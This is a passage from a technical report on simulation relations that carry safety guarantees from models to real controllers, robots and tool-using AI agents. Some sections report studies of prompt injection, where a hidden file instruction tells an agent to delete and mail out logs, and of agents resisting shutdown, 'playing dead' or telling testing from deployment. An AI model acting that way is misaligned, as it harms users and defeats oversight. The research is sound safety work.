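Lamport had a hunch that history and prophecy variables were all one needed, and suggested that Martín Abadi try to prove it. Abadi came back a few weeks later with a proof, though it needed assumptions that Lamport had not suspected. In the resulting theorem, if one system implements another, then adding history and prophecy variables to the first makes a refinement mapping possible, provided that:

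- the supplementary property of the detailed system doesn't smuggle in safety requirements that its steps fail to enforce,
- any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for the hidden part of the model's state, and
- one can recognize any behaviour the model forbids from its visible part and some finite portion of the whole.

These assumptions restrict safety proofs very little. Abadi and Lamport show that if the specifications are written properly, one can always prove the safety part with a refinement mapping. They did not know whether anything similar held for arbitrary liveness properties.

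Lynch and Vaandrager reach a similar result with relations. If every finite run of the detailed system has a match in the abstract one, there is a third system with a forward simulation from the detailed system to it and a backward simulation from it to the abstract system. Each state of this third system is a record of everything observed so far. Combining forward and backward simulations is therefore complete for safety, meaning that a proof of this form exists whenever the runs match.

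The proof may still be hard to find. Lamport and Merz say that the original prophecy variables were difficult to use even in simple examples, and that they never managed to apply them to realistic ones. In 2020 they proposed a simpler kind, which predicts which of a set of possible actions will happen next, such as which message a system will send. They describe realistic examples as "not too hard" with this kind.

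Hesselink objects to the finiteness assumption because a proof about a database might need to predict a transaction's sequence number, and it would be unacceptable to limit the number of transactions just to make the proof work. His alternative is an eternity variable, whose value is chosen before the run begins and never changes. Any run that conflicts with the value is discarded, and one has to prove that every real run is compatible with at least one value. With these variables, he proves completeness without the first two of Abadi and Lamport's assumptions and weakens the third to preservation of quiescence. He noticed the need for this weaker condition only after an earlier version with an incorrect theorem had been printed.

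### Proofs in layers

Forward and backward simulations can both be chained, so a long proof can go through several intermediate models, and different steps can use different kinds of simulation. For example, one step might use a forward simulation to drop irrelevant variables, and the next might use a backward simulation to reach a model in which choices are made early. Hesselink's definition of simulation covers both kinds, as well as eternity variables, and any composition of these simulations is again a simulation.

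A chain carries over only the claims that every layer carries over, which includes safety claims. But if one layer is a backward simulation, nested claims about open options may fail. If that layer also allows infinitely many partners, claims about infinite runs may fail too. A few combined relations don't chain at all. Lynch and Vaandrager show this for a relation that merges a backward and a forward simulation and has a finiteness condition.

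### When the policy comes from the model

So far the agent was fixed in advance and used the same perceptions and actions in both environments. Engineers often compute a policy from the model instead. *Memoryless concretization relation* (Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues, 2024) describes how to replace the real system with a finite model, find a policy for the model, and translate the policy back to the real system. Finite models are useful because they allow standard search methods, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths.

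The model's actions may now differ from the real ones. A model of a ferry on a tidal river might have just two states, "near bank" and "far bank", and one action, "cross". The real actions are "steer left" and "steer right", and the right choice depends on the current. The relation therefore needs a new move condition, which defines an alternating simulation relation:

If s and m are partners, then for every action b possible in m there is an action a possible in s such that every s′ in step(s, a) has a partner m′ in step_M(m, b).

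Each action in the model needs a counterpart in the real environment, because the policy may select it. For responses the requirement is reversed, and each one in the real environment needs a match in the model, because the policy has to handle it. For example, if a strong current sometimes returns the ferry to the near bank despite correct steering, then "cross" must have a move in the model from the near bank back to itself.

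Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi introduced these relations in 1998. Calbert and colleagues credit them with showing that an alternating simulation lets one turn any policy for the model into a policy for the real system under which every real run has a matching model run. One version of "the agent can reach its goal" therefore does carry over. If a policy reaches the goal in the model whatever the environment does, its translation reaches the goal in reality, as long as every real state matched to a model goal state is also a goal state. The cart with the dead battery is not a counterexample, because no policy in its model can guarantee getting near the wall.

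The same distinction appears in planning. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) calls a plan weak if it succeeds when the environment cooperates, and strong if it succeeds however the environment reacts. In the paper's example, a driver wants to get from location 11 to location 13, and any leg of the trip may cause a flat tire. The short route through location 12 is only a weak plan, because there is no spare tire there. The detour through 21, 31 and 22 is a strong plan, because there is a spare at every stop.

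Their framework uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. The framework describes the same agent at a high level and a low level, and maps each high-level action to a program of low-level actions. An earlier version, from 2017, assumed that the agent controlled every outcome. The new one separates the agent's action from the environment's reaction, so a plan can be required to succeed for every reaction. The main result is that a strong high-level plan has a strong low-level refinement, provided the agent can always carry out the high-level actions to completion. Otherwise, the agent could get stuck halfway through a program, as the cart did when its wheels jammed.

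### Translating actions back

Alternating simulation guarantees that a translated policy exists, but the policy may be awkward to run. The agent needs the exact real state, as in the earlier example with coarse readings, and may also have to run the whole model alongside the real system to keep track of which partner it is currently using.

Reissig and colleagues show the second problem with a small example, which can be pictured as a vehicle travelling between two ends of a track through a single middle position. The model has two middle states, one for vehicles coming from the left and one for vehicles coming from the right. A policy for the model can always continue to the far end without memory, by moving right in the first state and left in the second. In the real environment, both states correspond to the same position, so a policy without memory can't base its move on which way the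 vehicle came and will sometimes send it back. The real policy must therefore remember the information held in the model's states, and a practical model can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

Feedback refinement relations avoid both problems. The real action must be the same as the model action, as in the transfer theorem. For each real move to s′, the model must also have a matching move to every partner of s′, because the policy now receives a model state as its input. If a real state has several partners, the measurement may return any of them, so the policy must handle them all. In the transfer theorem, a single matching partner was enough because the agent received only perceptions, which all partners share.

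With such a relation, the controller consists of the model's policy and a device that converts measurements into model states, so it doesn't need the model itself while running. However, the model must include a larger set of possible moves, and the controller must apply the same action throughout each region of real states related to the same model state. Calbert and colleagues point out that if nearby trajectories drift apart, this can add so much uncertainty that no policy for the model succeeds.

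The memoryless concretization relation keeps the requirement that every partner of s′ has a matching move, but lets the real action depend on the exact real state, so the controller needs good sensors but not the model. This relation differs from ordinary alternating simulation only when regions overlap, because otherwise each real state has just one partner. An alternating simulation can always be turned into a memoryless one by adding moves to the model.

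How much those extra moves cost depends on the system. In one two-dimensional illustration from Calbert and colleagues, a model action needs 4 possible next states under alternating simulation and 15 under the memoryless relation. They also compare four relations on a simple task, in which a controller must move a system through five regions on a line, two of them overlapping, in as few steps as possible:

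| Relation | What the controller does | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | Runs the model and corrects its model state after each real move | 3 at worst |
| Predictive | Runs the model and works out the next model state before acting | 3 at worst, sometimes 2 |
| Feedforward | Follows a sequence of model states planned in advance | exactly 3 |
| Memoryless | Uses only the current real state and its partners | 4 at worst |

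The feedforward relation typically requires a system that feedback can stabilize, so that all the real states in one region end up in the same next region. The predictive controller can save a step because it distinguishes parts of a region that the model does not separate, but this requires more memory.

The order of the phrases in a relation's definition determines what information its controller needs. In the definition of alternating simulation, "there is an action a" comes after the real state, the model state and the model action, so the controller may need all three to choose a. The next model state comes after the real response, so the controller can only determine it once the real system has moved. In the predictive relation, the next model state comes before the real response, so it has to suit every possible response. Calbert and colleagues' two-way result covers all of these relations,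 with a mild extra assumption for the predictive and feedforward ones. An engineer can therefore choose which relation to prove based on the sensors and memory available.

### Controllers that receive only part of the state

Often a controller gets neither the exact real state nor a reliable model state. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a tank whose controller never receives the exact water level, only whether the water touches each of six level sensors. The controller should keep the water above one sensor and below another. It can open or close the inlet, and it can observe the outlet valve but not control it.

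They solve this by pairing model states with histories of perceptions and actions, which the controller always has, instead of with real states. If every history has a partner in the model, and every way of extending the history by one step has a matching model move, then a policy for the model becomes a policy for the real system. The controller looks up the model state for its history and takes the action that the policy prescribes there. The transfer theorem's relation would not be enough, because the controller doesn't know the real state and so can't use it to find a model state.

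There are infinitely many histories, so no one can check them one by one. The standard way around this is to let each model state be the set of real states that are still possible given the history. The water tank with the float switch, where each action takes effect one step late, shows how this works:

| Latest action | Reading | Levels still possible | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | low | 0 | closed |
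| open | low | 0 | open |
| open | low | 1 or 2 | open |
| open | low | 2 to 4 | open |
| open | high | 5 or 6 | open |
| close | high | 6 to 8 | closed |

The switch never reports the valve's position, but the controller can infer it from its own last action. The sets also show which actions are safe. At the first "high" reading, the level is 5 or 6 and the valve is open. If the controller chose "open" again, the level could reach 8 with the valve still open, and then 10 one step later, whatever the controller did next. So it must close the valve immediately.

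In a model built this way, the history determines the model state, and under this condition Lynch and Vaandrager's forward simulations always suffice. Majumdar and colleagues prove that if a system's finite histories determine its infinite behaviour, a successful policy exists for the model exactly when one exists for the real system.

The construction always ends if the real system has finitely many states. For infinite systems it may go on forever, even when a small model would be enough. In one example, a system shows A once, then B for one or more steps, and then possibly A forever. The construction produces a new set of possible states for every additional B, although the sets all have the same possible futures. The paper's remedy is to track the possible states forwards while also working backwards to group together states with the same future. The model is sound after any number of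 rounds, so one can stop, try to compute a policy from it, and resume if there is none. If some suitable finite model allows a policy, this procedure eventually finds one. But there is no general test for whether the model is complete, so a long search without success doesn't prove that no policy exists.

This method assumes that the property to be enforced concerns only perceptions and actions, such as "the top sensor never reads wet". Safety often depends on something the controller cannot perceive, like the exact water level. *Abstraction-Based Output-Feedback Control with State-Based Specifications* (Schmuck, 2021) extends feedback refinement relations to this case by treating what the controller observes and what the property requires as two separate features of a state. A single state of the finite model can then be compatible with several readings and with several answers to whether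 the property holds, and the readings and answers need not be connected. Schmuck's algorithm searches for a policy that enforces the property despite both kinds of uncertainty.

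## Relations that hold approximately or with high probability

All the relations so far require every real move to have an exact match in the model. A model fitted to measurements rarely achieves this. A real cart might cover 31 cm where its model allows at most 30, or its brakes might fail once in a thousand uses. Looser relations let paired states lie a small distance apart, let the match fail with a small probability, or both. Safety proofs still carry over, but with a weaker guarantee, which usually weakens further as the run gets longer.

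### States that stay close together

In the distance version, a real state and a model state can be partners if they are at most a distance e apart. The move condition then requires every real move to have a model move that ends within e of where the real move ends. The safety condition requires a model state to count as unsafe if any real state within e of it is unsafe, so the agent needs extra clearance in the model. If e is 0.3 m and the agent always stays 0.5 m from the obstacles in the model, it stays at least 0.2 m from them in the real environment. If it stays only 0.25 m away in the model, there is no guarantee that it avoids them in the real environment.

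Apart from perceptions, this is an ordinary simulation relation with a larger unsafe set, and the same induction applies. The difficulty is finding an e that holds for the whole run. Suppose each move adds an error of up to 0.15 m. If earlier errors persist, the gap can reach 0.3 m after two moves and 15 m after a hundred. But if the system halves the existing gap at each move, as a robot might when it steers back to its planned path, a gap that starts below 0.3 m never exceeds 0.3 m, because 0.3/2 + 0.15 = 0.3. In general, if a fraction α of the gap survives each move and each move adds at most b, the gap settles at or below b/(1 − α). If moves enlarge the gap instead, it grows exponentially and the model is useful only for short runs.

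### Close states with different perceptions

The perception condition is harder to relax. The original cart stops when its sensor reads "near", which happens at 100 cm or less. Suppose the real cart is at 101 cm and the model's cart is at 99 cm. The real cart goes and the model's cart stops. One move later, the real cart may be at 61 cm, which would widen the gap from 2 cm to 38 cm. If the agent has memory, a single different reading can change everything it does afterwards.

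The proof of the transfer theorem fails once the actions differ. One remedy is to put the sensor error into the model, as with the dirty sensor. The model's sensor may then give either reading at any distance within e of the threshold, so every real state again has a partner with the same perception. The agent has to be safe in the model whichever reading it gets. A second remedy is to require that similar perceptions lead to similar actions, which rules out agents with sharp thresholds. A third is to allow the agent any action, as Moon and Varshney do, which makes perceptions irrelevant.

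### Measuring only the distance that matters

Even when the real system's equations are unknown, one can run it alongside the model and measure how far apart they get. The standard method takes the largest distance over all tasks and controllers, then enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal region by that amount. Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* that much of this distance is irrelevant to safety.

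Ghosh and colleagues compute their metric only from cases where a controller succeeds in the model but fails on the real system. For each case, they measure the model run's clearance, which is how far it stayed from failing. The largest clearance becomes the required margin. If a model run has more clearance than this margin, the real run also succeeds, because no case of real failure had a clearance above the margin. Under a mild assumption about the controllers, they prove that no smaller margin would work for all tasks.

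In the simplest example, the model wrongly assumes that the control input also affects a second coordinate. The system has to end within 0.5 of a target. The worst-case distance between system and model is 0.43, so the model would have to end within 0.07 of the target. The new metric gives a distance of 0, because the model's error never causes a failure.

They also controlled the altitude of a four-rotor drone using a model with the wrong thrust. When the model underestimated the thrust, the new metric was again 0. When it overestimated the thrust, the metric was 0.1, while the worst-case distance over controllers that were safe in the model was 0.49.

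Both kinds of distance are estimated from random samples, which can miss the worst cases. When the thrust was overestimated, the estimated worst-case distance was 0.30 over all controllers but 0.49 over the safe ones alone. The true maximum over all controllers must be at least as large as the maximum over the safe ones, so the first estimate was too low by at least 0.19.

Taking at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1) samples guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that the margin fails for at most a fraction ε of cases. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 2,964 samples. The guarantee applies to cases drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

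Ghosh and colleagues used this number of samples to test a lane-keeping controller on a car in a driving simulator, with a much simpler set of equations as the model. The car had to stay within 0.5 m of the center of its lane. It failed in 445 of the 2,964 scenarios. The resulting margin was 0.34 m, so the car has to stay within 0.16 m of the center in the model.

Perception errors caused these failures. In one scenario, a car ahead hid a lane marking, and the image-processing software mistook the leftmost marking for the central one. The metric includes such errors because it compares whole runs, including how the controller responds to its readings. But using a single margin for all scenarios makes the car keep 0.34 m of extra clearance even when nothing blocks its view.

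### Steps that match with high probability

The probabilistic version compares the probabilities of moves in the model with those in the real environment. Suppose "go" moves the real cart 20 cm or 40 cm with probability 0.50 each, while the model uses probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. A joint draw of the two moves, called a coupling, can make them agree 98% of the time while each cart still follows its own probabilities. For every pair of partners and every action, the relation requires a coupling under which the next states are also partners, except with probability at most d. In this example, d is 0.02.

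Once a step fails to match, the relation gives no information about the rest of the run. The probability of at least one failed match in n steps is at most nd, so the real environment's probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most the model's probability plus nd. If d is 0.001, the extra term is 0.1 for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is 1, so the bound no longer limits the probability.

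If the chance of a mismatch is at most d at every step, whatever has happened before, we can replace nd with 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. For d = 0.001, this is still 63% over 1,000 steps, or 17 minutes for an agent that acts once a second. The bound can be exact, because if the chance is exactly d at every step and any mismatch makes the brakes fail and the cart crash, the probability of a crash is 63%. To keep the bound below 1% over 1,000 steps, d must be about 0.00001 or less.

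The distance version and the probabilistic version tolerate different errors. A distance of a few centimeters covers a small error at every step, but not a brake failure. A small d covers rare brake failures, but if the real cart always moves 30.1 cm where the model's cart moves 30 cm, no step matches exactly and d is 1. Many applications therefore combine the two versions.

### Probabilities with a worst case

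If the probabilities in the real environment are known, the safety guarantee need not weaken at each step. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this for neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning, whose commands sometimes fail or run twice. They group the real states into boxes. The model treats the exact position within a box as a choice without a probability, but keeps the known probabilities of the faults. A program computes the highest probability of a safety failure over all possible choices.

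They prove by induction on k that the real probability of failure within k steps is at most this worst case. The chance of failing within k steps is an average, over the possible next states, of the chance of failing within k − 1 steps. By the induction hypothesis, each next state's chance is at most the worst case for the box that contains it.

The resulting bound can be pessimistic. Suppose the cart's "stop" command fails 1% of the time, and the cart then moves as if the command were "go". In the three-state model, a single failure near the wall can cause a crash, so the bound for the first ten steps near the wall is 9.6%. But the real cart is still more than 60 cm away when it first gets near the wall, so crashing takes at least two failures, which has a probability of at most 0.43%. Splitting the near state at 60 cm, as before, lowers the bound to 0.43%.

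Bacci and Parker's program also splits model states automatically to tighten its bounds. They applied it to two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. The method assumes that one knows the fault probabilities and the environment's equations.

### Two vehicles at an intersection

Schön, Haesaert and Soudjani (2025), in *Formal Control for Uncertain Systems via Contract-Based Probabilistic Surrogates*, combine a distance with a probability. Their agent is a car that must cross a priority road while another vehicle approaches. The full description has nine dimensions, three for the agent's car and six for the other vehicle. The model has four dimensions, a position and a speed for each vehicle.

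To make up for the missing details, the model includes an imaginary adversary, which sets the other vehicle's direction of travel at each step. It can choose anything within the range where the model is meant to apply. The model therefore allows everything the real vehicle can do within that range, and this part of the relation is exact. The remaining losses arise as follows:

| Simplification | Distance | Highest mismatch probability per step |
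|---|---|---|
| From nine dimensions to four | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed values for uncertain parameters and a simpler adversary | 0 | 3.64% |
| Division of the four dimensions into a grid | 0.2 | 14.96% |
| Total | 0.2 | 18.60% |

Both kinds of loss add up across chained relations. Most of the loss here comes from the grid, and a finer grid would reduce it but require more computation. The zero in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because with the example's parameters the dimension dropped from the agent's car has no effect on its position or speed, and the other vehicle does not react to the agent.

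With losses this large, the guarantee shrinks within a few steps. From one starting position, the controller crosses before the other vehicle, with a guaranteed success rate of 58%. In 1,000 simulated runs, the actual rate was about 67%. From another position it waits, which takes longer, and the guarantee falls to 19%, compared with an actual rate of about 41%. Failures include collisions and leaving the modelled stretch of road before reaching the target.

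Schön and colleagues stopped and discarded any run in which the other vehicle left the range where the model applies, so these rates describe only runs in which the main assumption held. They also assume perfect perception. The method makes a nine-dimensional problem manageable, but a guarantee of 58% is far too low for a real car.

### Learned models with error bounds

If we know how wrong a learned model can be, we can build the error into it. Suppose the model predicts that a cart will move 30 cm, with an error of at most 2 cm. We then let the cart in the model move anywhere from 28 to 32 cm, so that every real move has an exact match and no probability is lost at any step. The hard part is finding an error bound that also holds between the data points.

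*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* uses Gaussian process regression, which gives each prediction an uncertainty σ that tends to grow with distance from the data. In its simplest form, the error bound is B times σ, where B limits how sharply the true function can vary. No finite set of measurements can establish B by itself, because the function might spike between two of them. Deriving B requires other knowledge, such as a limit on how quickly the dynamics change from state to state.

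Compression adds another uncertainty, because two real states with the same compressed state may have different next states. The method therefore learns the set of possible next states, and the model includes a transition to each. In the largest test, a robot steered by a neural network had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its state had 26 numbers, two for its position and 24 for distance readings in different directions. The method compressed these to two numbers and verified about 48% of the compressed space.

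The rest is not necessarily unsafe. One region near an obstacle contains the starting points of both a safe run and an unsafe one, so neither "safe" nor "unsafe" would be correct for the whole region. But verification without compression can do much worse. In a six-dimensional example, it ran for 51 minutes and showed only that the system reaches the goal from states already in the goal.

The compressed map shows the goal, the obstacles and the outer boundary correctly with a stated confidence of at least 99.99%. This figure is not a per-step probability of success. If the map is correct in these respects and B is right, the guarantee holds for runs of any length.

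### Policies trained on a reduced model

The sum of the mismatches stays bounded if they shrink fast enough. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, use this to transfer a flight policy to a simulated quadrotor without retraining. They train the policy on a reduced model that contains only position and velocity and lets the policy set the drone's tilt directly. The full drone takes time to reach a commanded tilt, so a separate low-level controller has to track the commands.

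The two systems differ only as far as the actual tilt differs from the commanded one. Rabiei and colleagues first show that the total mismatch over a run is at most the sum of the mismatches at each step. They then bound each of these by the expected tracking error. The resulting probability that the drone stays safe for the whole run is at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

where

- δ is the failure probability allowed in the reduced model,
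- L is how strongly an error in tilt changes the probabilities of the next state,
- e₀ is the tracking error at the start,
- α is the fraction of the tracking error that survives each step,
- β is the error added per unit of change in the command, and
- D limits the total expected change in the commands over the run.

For example, suppose L is 0.01 per degree, α is 0.5, β is 1, there is no initial error and the commands change by 5 degrees in total. The guarantee then drops by 0.1. The formula does not include the number of steps, but D grows with the length of the run if the policy keeps changing its commands.

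In the experiment, the policy flew the drone to a goal on the edge of the safe region, from 100 starting points for each setting of the low-level controller. The drone left the safe region only with settings that gave a slow response and poorly damped oscillations, and these settings also had the largest tracking errors.

This agrees with the formula's prediction that better tracking means safer flight, but it does not test the bound. The simulated drone's equations contain no noise, so two slightly different tilts always lead to different next states. The mismatch is 1 however small the difference in tilt, so no finite L exists. A relation based on distance would suit this drone better.

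### Certificates built from an agent's logs

Agents that use software tools produce detailed logs, which can be used to estimate a model of their environment. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, place a filter between a language model and its tools, and compute an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm. Their environment model reduces the whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. An engineer chooses these facts and lists the possible results of each tool call, and the probabilities of those results are estimated from the logs.

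The calculation takes the worst case over all probabilities reasonably compatible with the logs and over every action the filter permits. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the calculation uses the worst result listed for that action. Because the certificate holds for any agent behind the filter, it requires no perception condition, and nobody has to recompute it when a new language model replaces the old one.

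Baheri and Wei first tested this in a small grid world where they could compute the true risk. They drew 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true worst-case risk never exceeded the certified bound. The bounds were conservative, averaging 7.4% with the larger sets, while the true risk averaged 0.8%.

They then built a file system in which an agent had to make an authorized change. In some episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. They ran seven controllers, one scripted and six based on small open-weight language models, for 150 episodes each. Without the filter, the least safe controller caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes. With the filter, no controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes.

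The weak point is the assumption that when two transcripts agree on every listed fact, each possible next result has the same probability after both. If the absolute differences between these probabilities instead sum to at most η, the certificate rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. This is the earlier bound of n times d, with n = T and d = η/2.

Baheri and Wei looked for such differences in the logs. When they removed from the list the fact recording whether the agent has confirmation, the test detected the problem in four of the seven cases it could check. With the full list it detected nothing, but it could not have shown that the list was good enough. The largest difference it measured was 0.08, well within what chance alone would produce. If that difference were real, it would add 0.4 to the certificate over ten steps, when the permitted risk was only 0.05.

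### Agents that do not resist shutdown

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an AI agent that does not resist shutdown in testing will resist it in a slightly different environment. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave.

Their first result is about agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Such an agent adapts to its environment, so a change in the environment can change its behaviour too. The distance between two environments depends on how much their rewards and next-state probabilities differ, with later differences counting for less. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in one environment shuts down after at most N steps on average. Then in any environment close enough to it, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down after at most N + 1 steps on average,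 provided that no other state is too similar to a shutdown state.

Without this last requirement, an arbitrarily small change can destroy the guarantee. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with a sleep mode, from which the agent can try to wake at each step with a 0.001 chance of success. The new environment is very close to the old one, because sleeping gives almost the same reward as shutdown and nearly always leads to more sleeping. Lowering the chance of waking can make the difference arbitrarily small. But the agent now never shuts down, and if it keeps trying to wake, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 steps. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead", after similar behaviour by digital organisms in evolution experiments.

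The problem arises because their distance compares rewards and next states, but not whether a state counts as shutdown. A simulation relation cannot pair the sleep mode with shutdown, however unlikely the agent is to wake, because this would violate the safety condition. The theorem prevents the same pairing by requiring shutdown states to be unlike all others.

Their second result is about fixed policies, such as a language model that has finished training. It requires that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. For small enough changes in the environment, the probability of eventually shutting down then falls by less than a fixed multiple of the size of the change. With a single shutdown state, this multiple is

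(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the agent tends to take a long time to shut down. The multiple is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99. In the second case, a change of only 0.00001 could lower the probability of shutdown by about 0.1.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful in practice. Their definition of safety is also weak, because an agent can meet it even if it resists for a while before shutting down. Adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step would make any agent safe by this definition.

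No guarantee is possible if the policy can distinguish testing from deployment with certainty. Exact simulation relations avoid this problem because their perception condition requires that the agent receive the same perceptions in both environments, so it can't tell them apart. In the approximate case, the problem gets worse as agents become more capable and detect smaller differences between the environments.

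### Why optimization finds a model's errors

These stability results suggest that a small error in a model does little harm under the right conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) raises the opposite concern, that a model can be accurate for nearly all policies and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose the best one.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each of which fails 5% of the time in the real environment. The model gives the correct failure rate for 990 of them and a rate of zero for the other ten. Its average error is only 0.05 percentage points, and it gives the correct rate for a randomly chosen policy with 99% probability. But choosing the policy with the lowest failure rate in the model always selects one of the ten. Searching more policies makes it more likely that the search includes at least one such error.

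This limits what one can conclude from tests on random samples. The guarantee of Ghosh and colleagues allows the margin to fail for up to 1% of randomly drawn cases. An optimizer may settle on a controller for which the margin fails, because it does not draw at random.

For example, Baheri and Wei also built a filter for their file system that treated the probabilities estimated from the logs as exact. The logs came from a competent agent that never did anything dangerous, so the estimated model gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero. The certified risk was therefore zero, and the filter forbade nothing. The competent agent still succeeded 99% of the time, but an adversarial controller caused harm in all 200 repetitions. An optimizer can also cause harm without seeking it, because if the dangerous route is a shortcut, it will look like the best plan in a model that leaves out the danger.

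The remedy is a bound that holds for all policies at once, however the policy was chosen. Baheri and Wei's certificate works this way, so they can use the same logs to design the filter and to certify it. Low average error, or low error along the routes that earlier agents took, is not enough.

When the simulation relation is exact, the model's only errors are extra moves that the real environment can't make. These errors can cause false alarms that lead the optimizer to reject a good policy, but they can't lead it to accept an unsafe one.

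This protection does not extend to performance, because claims that something can happen don't carry over from the model to the real environment. A planner that relied on the three-state model's single move from far to near would predict an arrival time that is much too early, but its cart still wouldn't crash.

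## Machine-checked proofs for AI agents that use software tools

An exact simulation relation is easiest to get when the agent works entirely through software. A language model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send an email, read a file or pay a bill. Another program receives these calls and runs the tools. The list of tools is fixed and each call has a definite form, so one can describe the possible effects of every call in advance. The program that runs the tools is ordinary code, so one can describe it exactly instead of fitting a model to measurements. The services behind the tools, such as banks and hotels, are less predictable, and many of the remaining assumptions concern them.

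The proof can also omit the agent and show that the environment model is safe whatever the agent does. The perception condition is then unnecessary. This helps a great deal with language models, because nobody knows how to prove much about their behaviour.

Few environments are safe for every agent as they stand. The cart, for example, crashes if its agent always chooses "go". A gate between the agent and the motor can make it safe for all agents by blocking "go" whenever the sensor reads "near". The cart then stops at least 61 cm from the wall, even if the agent always chooses "go". But the gate needs correct readings, as the agent did before, so a dirty sensor can still cause a crash.

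### A gate that asks for proofs

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate that lets an agent's action through only if the agent proves that the action is safe. The gate is meant for people who rely on an agent they cannot inspect, such as a family using a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language. In this example, the contract allows the agent to commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock runs the agent, keeps the passport and controls the tools.

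Each tool comes with a model that specifies which states may occur while the tool runs. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, and the agent supplies a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. If the proof is correct, the call runs. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent gets an error message. The agent has to prove two things, for every state that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can observe:

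1. The tool's model allows at least one state for this call.
2. Every state that the model allows, during the call as well as at the end, satisfies the contract.

The second requirement makes the contract an invariant, which the agent proves one call at a time. The first rules out proofs that succeed only because the model allows no states. For example, if a payment tool's model covers only payments in euros, it allows no states for a payment in dollars. "Every allowed state satisfies the contract" would then be true of a dollar payment, whatever that payment did.

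The state may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must also cover the changes that can occur during a stated number of the Airlock's steps. If the agent takes longer, it must start again from a newer observation.

Fixed rules could also keep the agent within its budget, but they tend to forbid harmless actions. A cap of €600 per night is safe for a three-night trip, but it rules out spending €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the others, even though the total of €1,900 is within budget. With proofs, the agent can use any split it can prove is within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any call a safe gate admits, given the same models and observations, also meets the two requirements above. The requirements are therefore no stricter than necessary for safety, though an agent that fails to find a proof still cannot act.

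As with the water tank, an obvious safety limit may fail as an invariant. Suppose an agent runs computing jobs that go on costing money while they shut down. "The bill is within the budget" then has the same flaw as "the level is below 10", because by the time the bill reaches the limit it is too late to stop. The Airlock therefore takes steps of its own between the agent's calls, and someone must prove beforehand that these steps can preserve the contract from every state that satisfies it. For the computing jobs, the contract reserves money for the shutdown:

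bill + cost per minute × minutes needed to shut down ≤ budget

If the budget is €1,000, the jobs cost €10 a minute and a shutdown takes 3 minutes, the shutdown must begin by the time the bill reaches €970. If the Airlock checks the bill once a minute, it must start the shutdown at the first check that shows more than €960.

### The record and what it describes

All of this concerns the Airlock's record of bookings, payments and messages. Keeping the record within the contract is of little use if the record is wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore define a relation between records and "worlds". A world includes what the bank has actually charged and which messages people have received. It is still a mathematical object, so in this report's terms it is a state of the real environment, and the record is a state of the model.

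In the cart example, the model run existed only in the proof. Here the Airlock keeps the model state in memory and uses it to decide which calls may run. After each real move, that stored state must therefore match the real one, and it isn't enough for some other model state to match.

Three assumptions connect the two sides:

- **Coverage:** a tool's model allows every record that can arise while the tool runs.
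- **Fidelity:** the record correctly describes the real state when the contract starts, and continues to do so whatever happens during later steps.
- **Adequacy:** if a record satisfies the contract, every real state that it correctly describes is safe.

Adequacy is the safety condition stated the other way round. Coverage and fidelity together do the work of the start and move conditions.

The world-safety theorem follows by the usual induction. When the contract starts, the record satisfies it and describes the real state. Every later step is either one of the Airlock's own or a call with a correct proof. By coverage, each step produces only records the model allows, and the proof shows these satisfy the contract. By fidelity, these records describe the real state, and by adequacy, the real state is safe. This holds at every instant until the contract closes, even during a call that never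 returns. The theorem also assumes that the proof checker accepts only true statements and that the Airlock follows its program.

Whether fidelity holds depends on what the entries in the record mean. An entry that means "the hotel confirmed a room on Monday" stays true even if the hotel cancels on Tuesday. If the entry means "the family has a room", fidelity requires either that the hotel honours its bookings or that the record changes when the hotel cancels. The first meaning makes fidelity easier to establish but adequacy harder, because a past confirmation doesn't guarantee the family a place to sleep.

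### A payment ledger with numbers

Ciliberto and colleagues use a payment ledger to show how one can establish these assumptions. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction to the provider, it reserves the full amount in a protected ledger. Each instruction has a spending limit, and the provider may charge less, charge later or never charge at all. The argument is a chain of three inequalities:

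total charged ≤ total limits sent ≤ total reserved ≤ budget

The figures below illustrate it for the travel budget of €2,000.

| Event | Charged | Limits sent | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Airlock reserves €900 for the first night | €0 | €0 | €900 |
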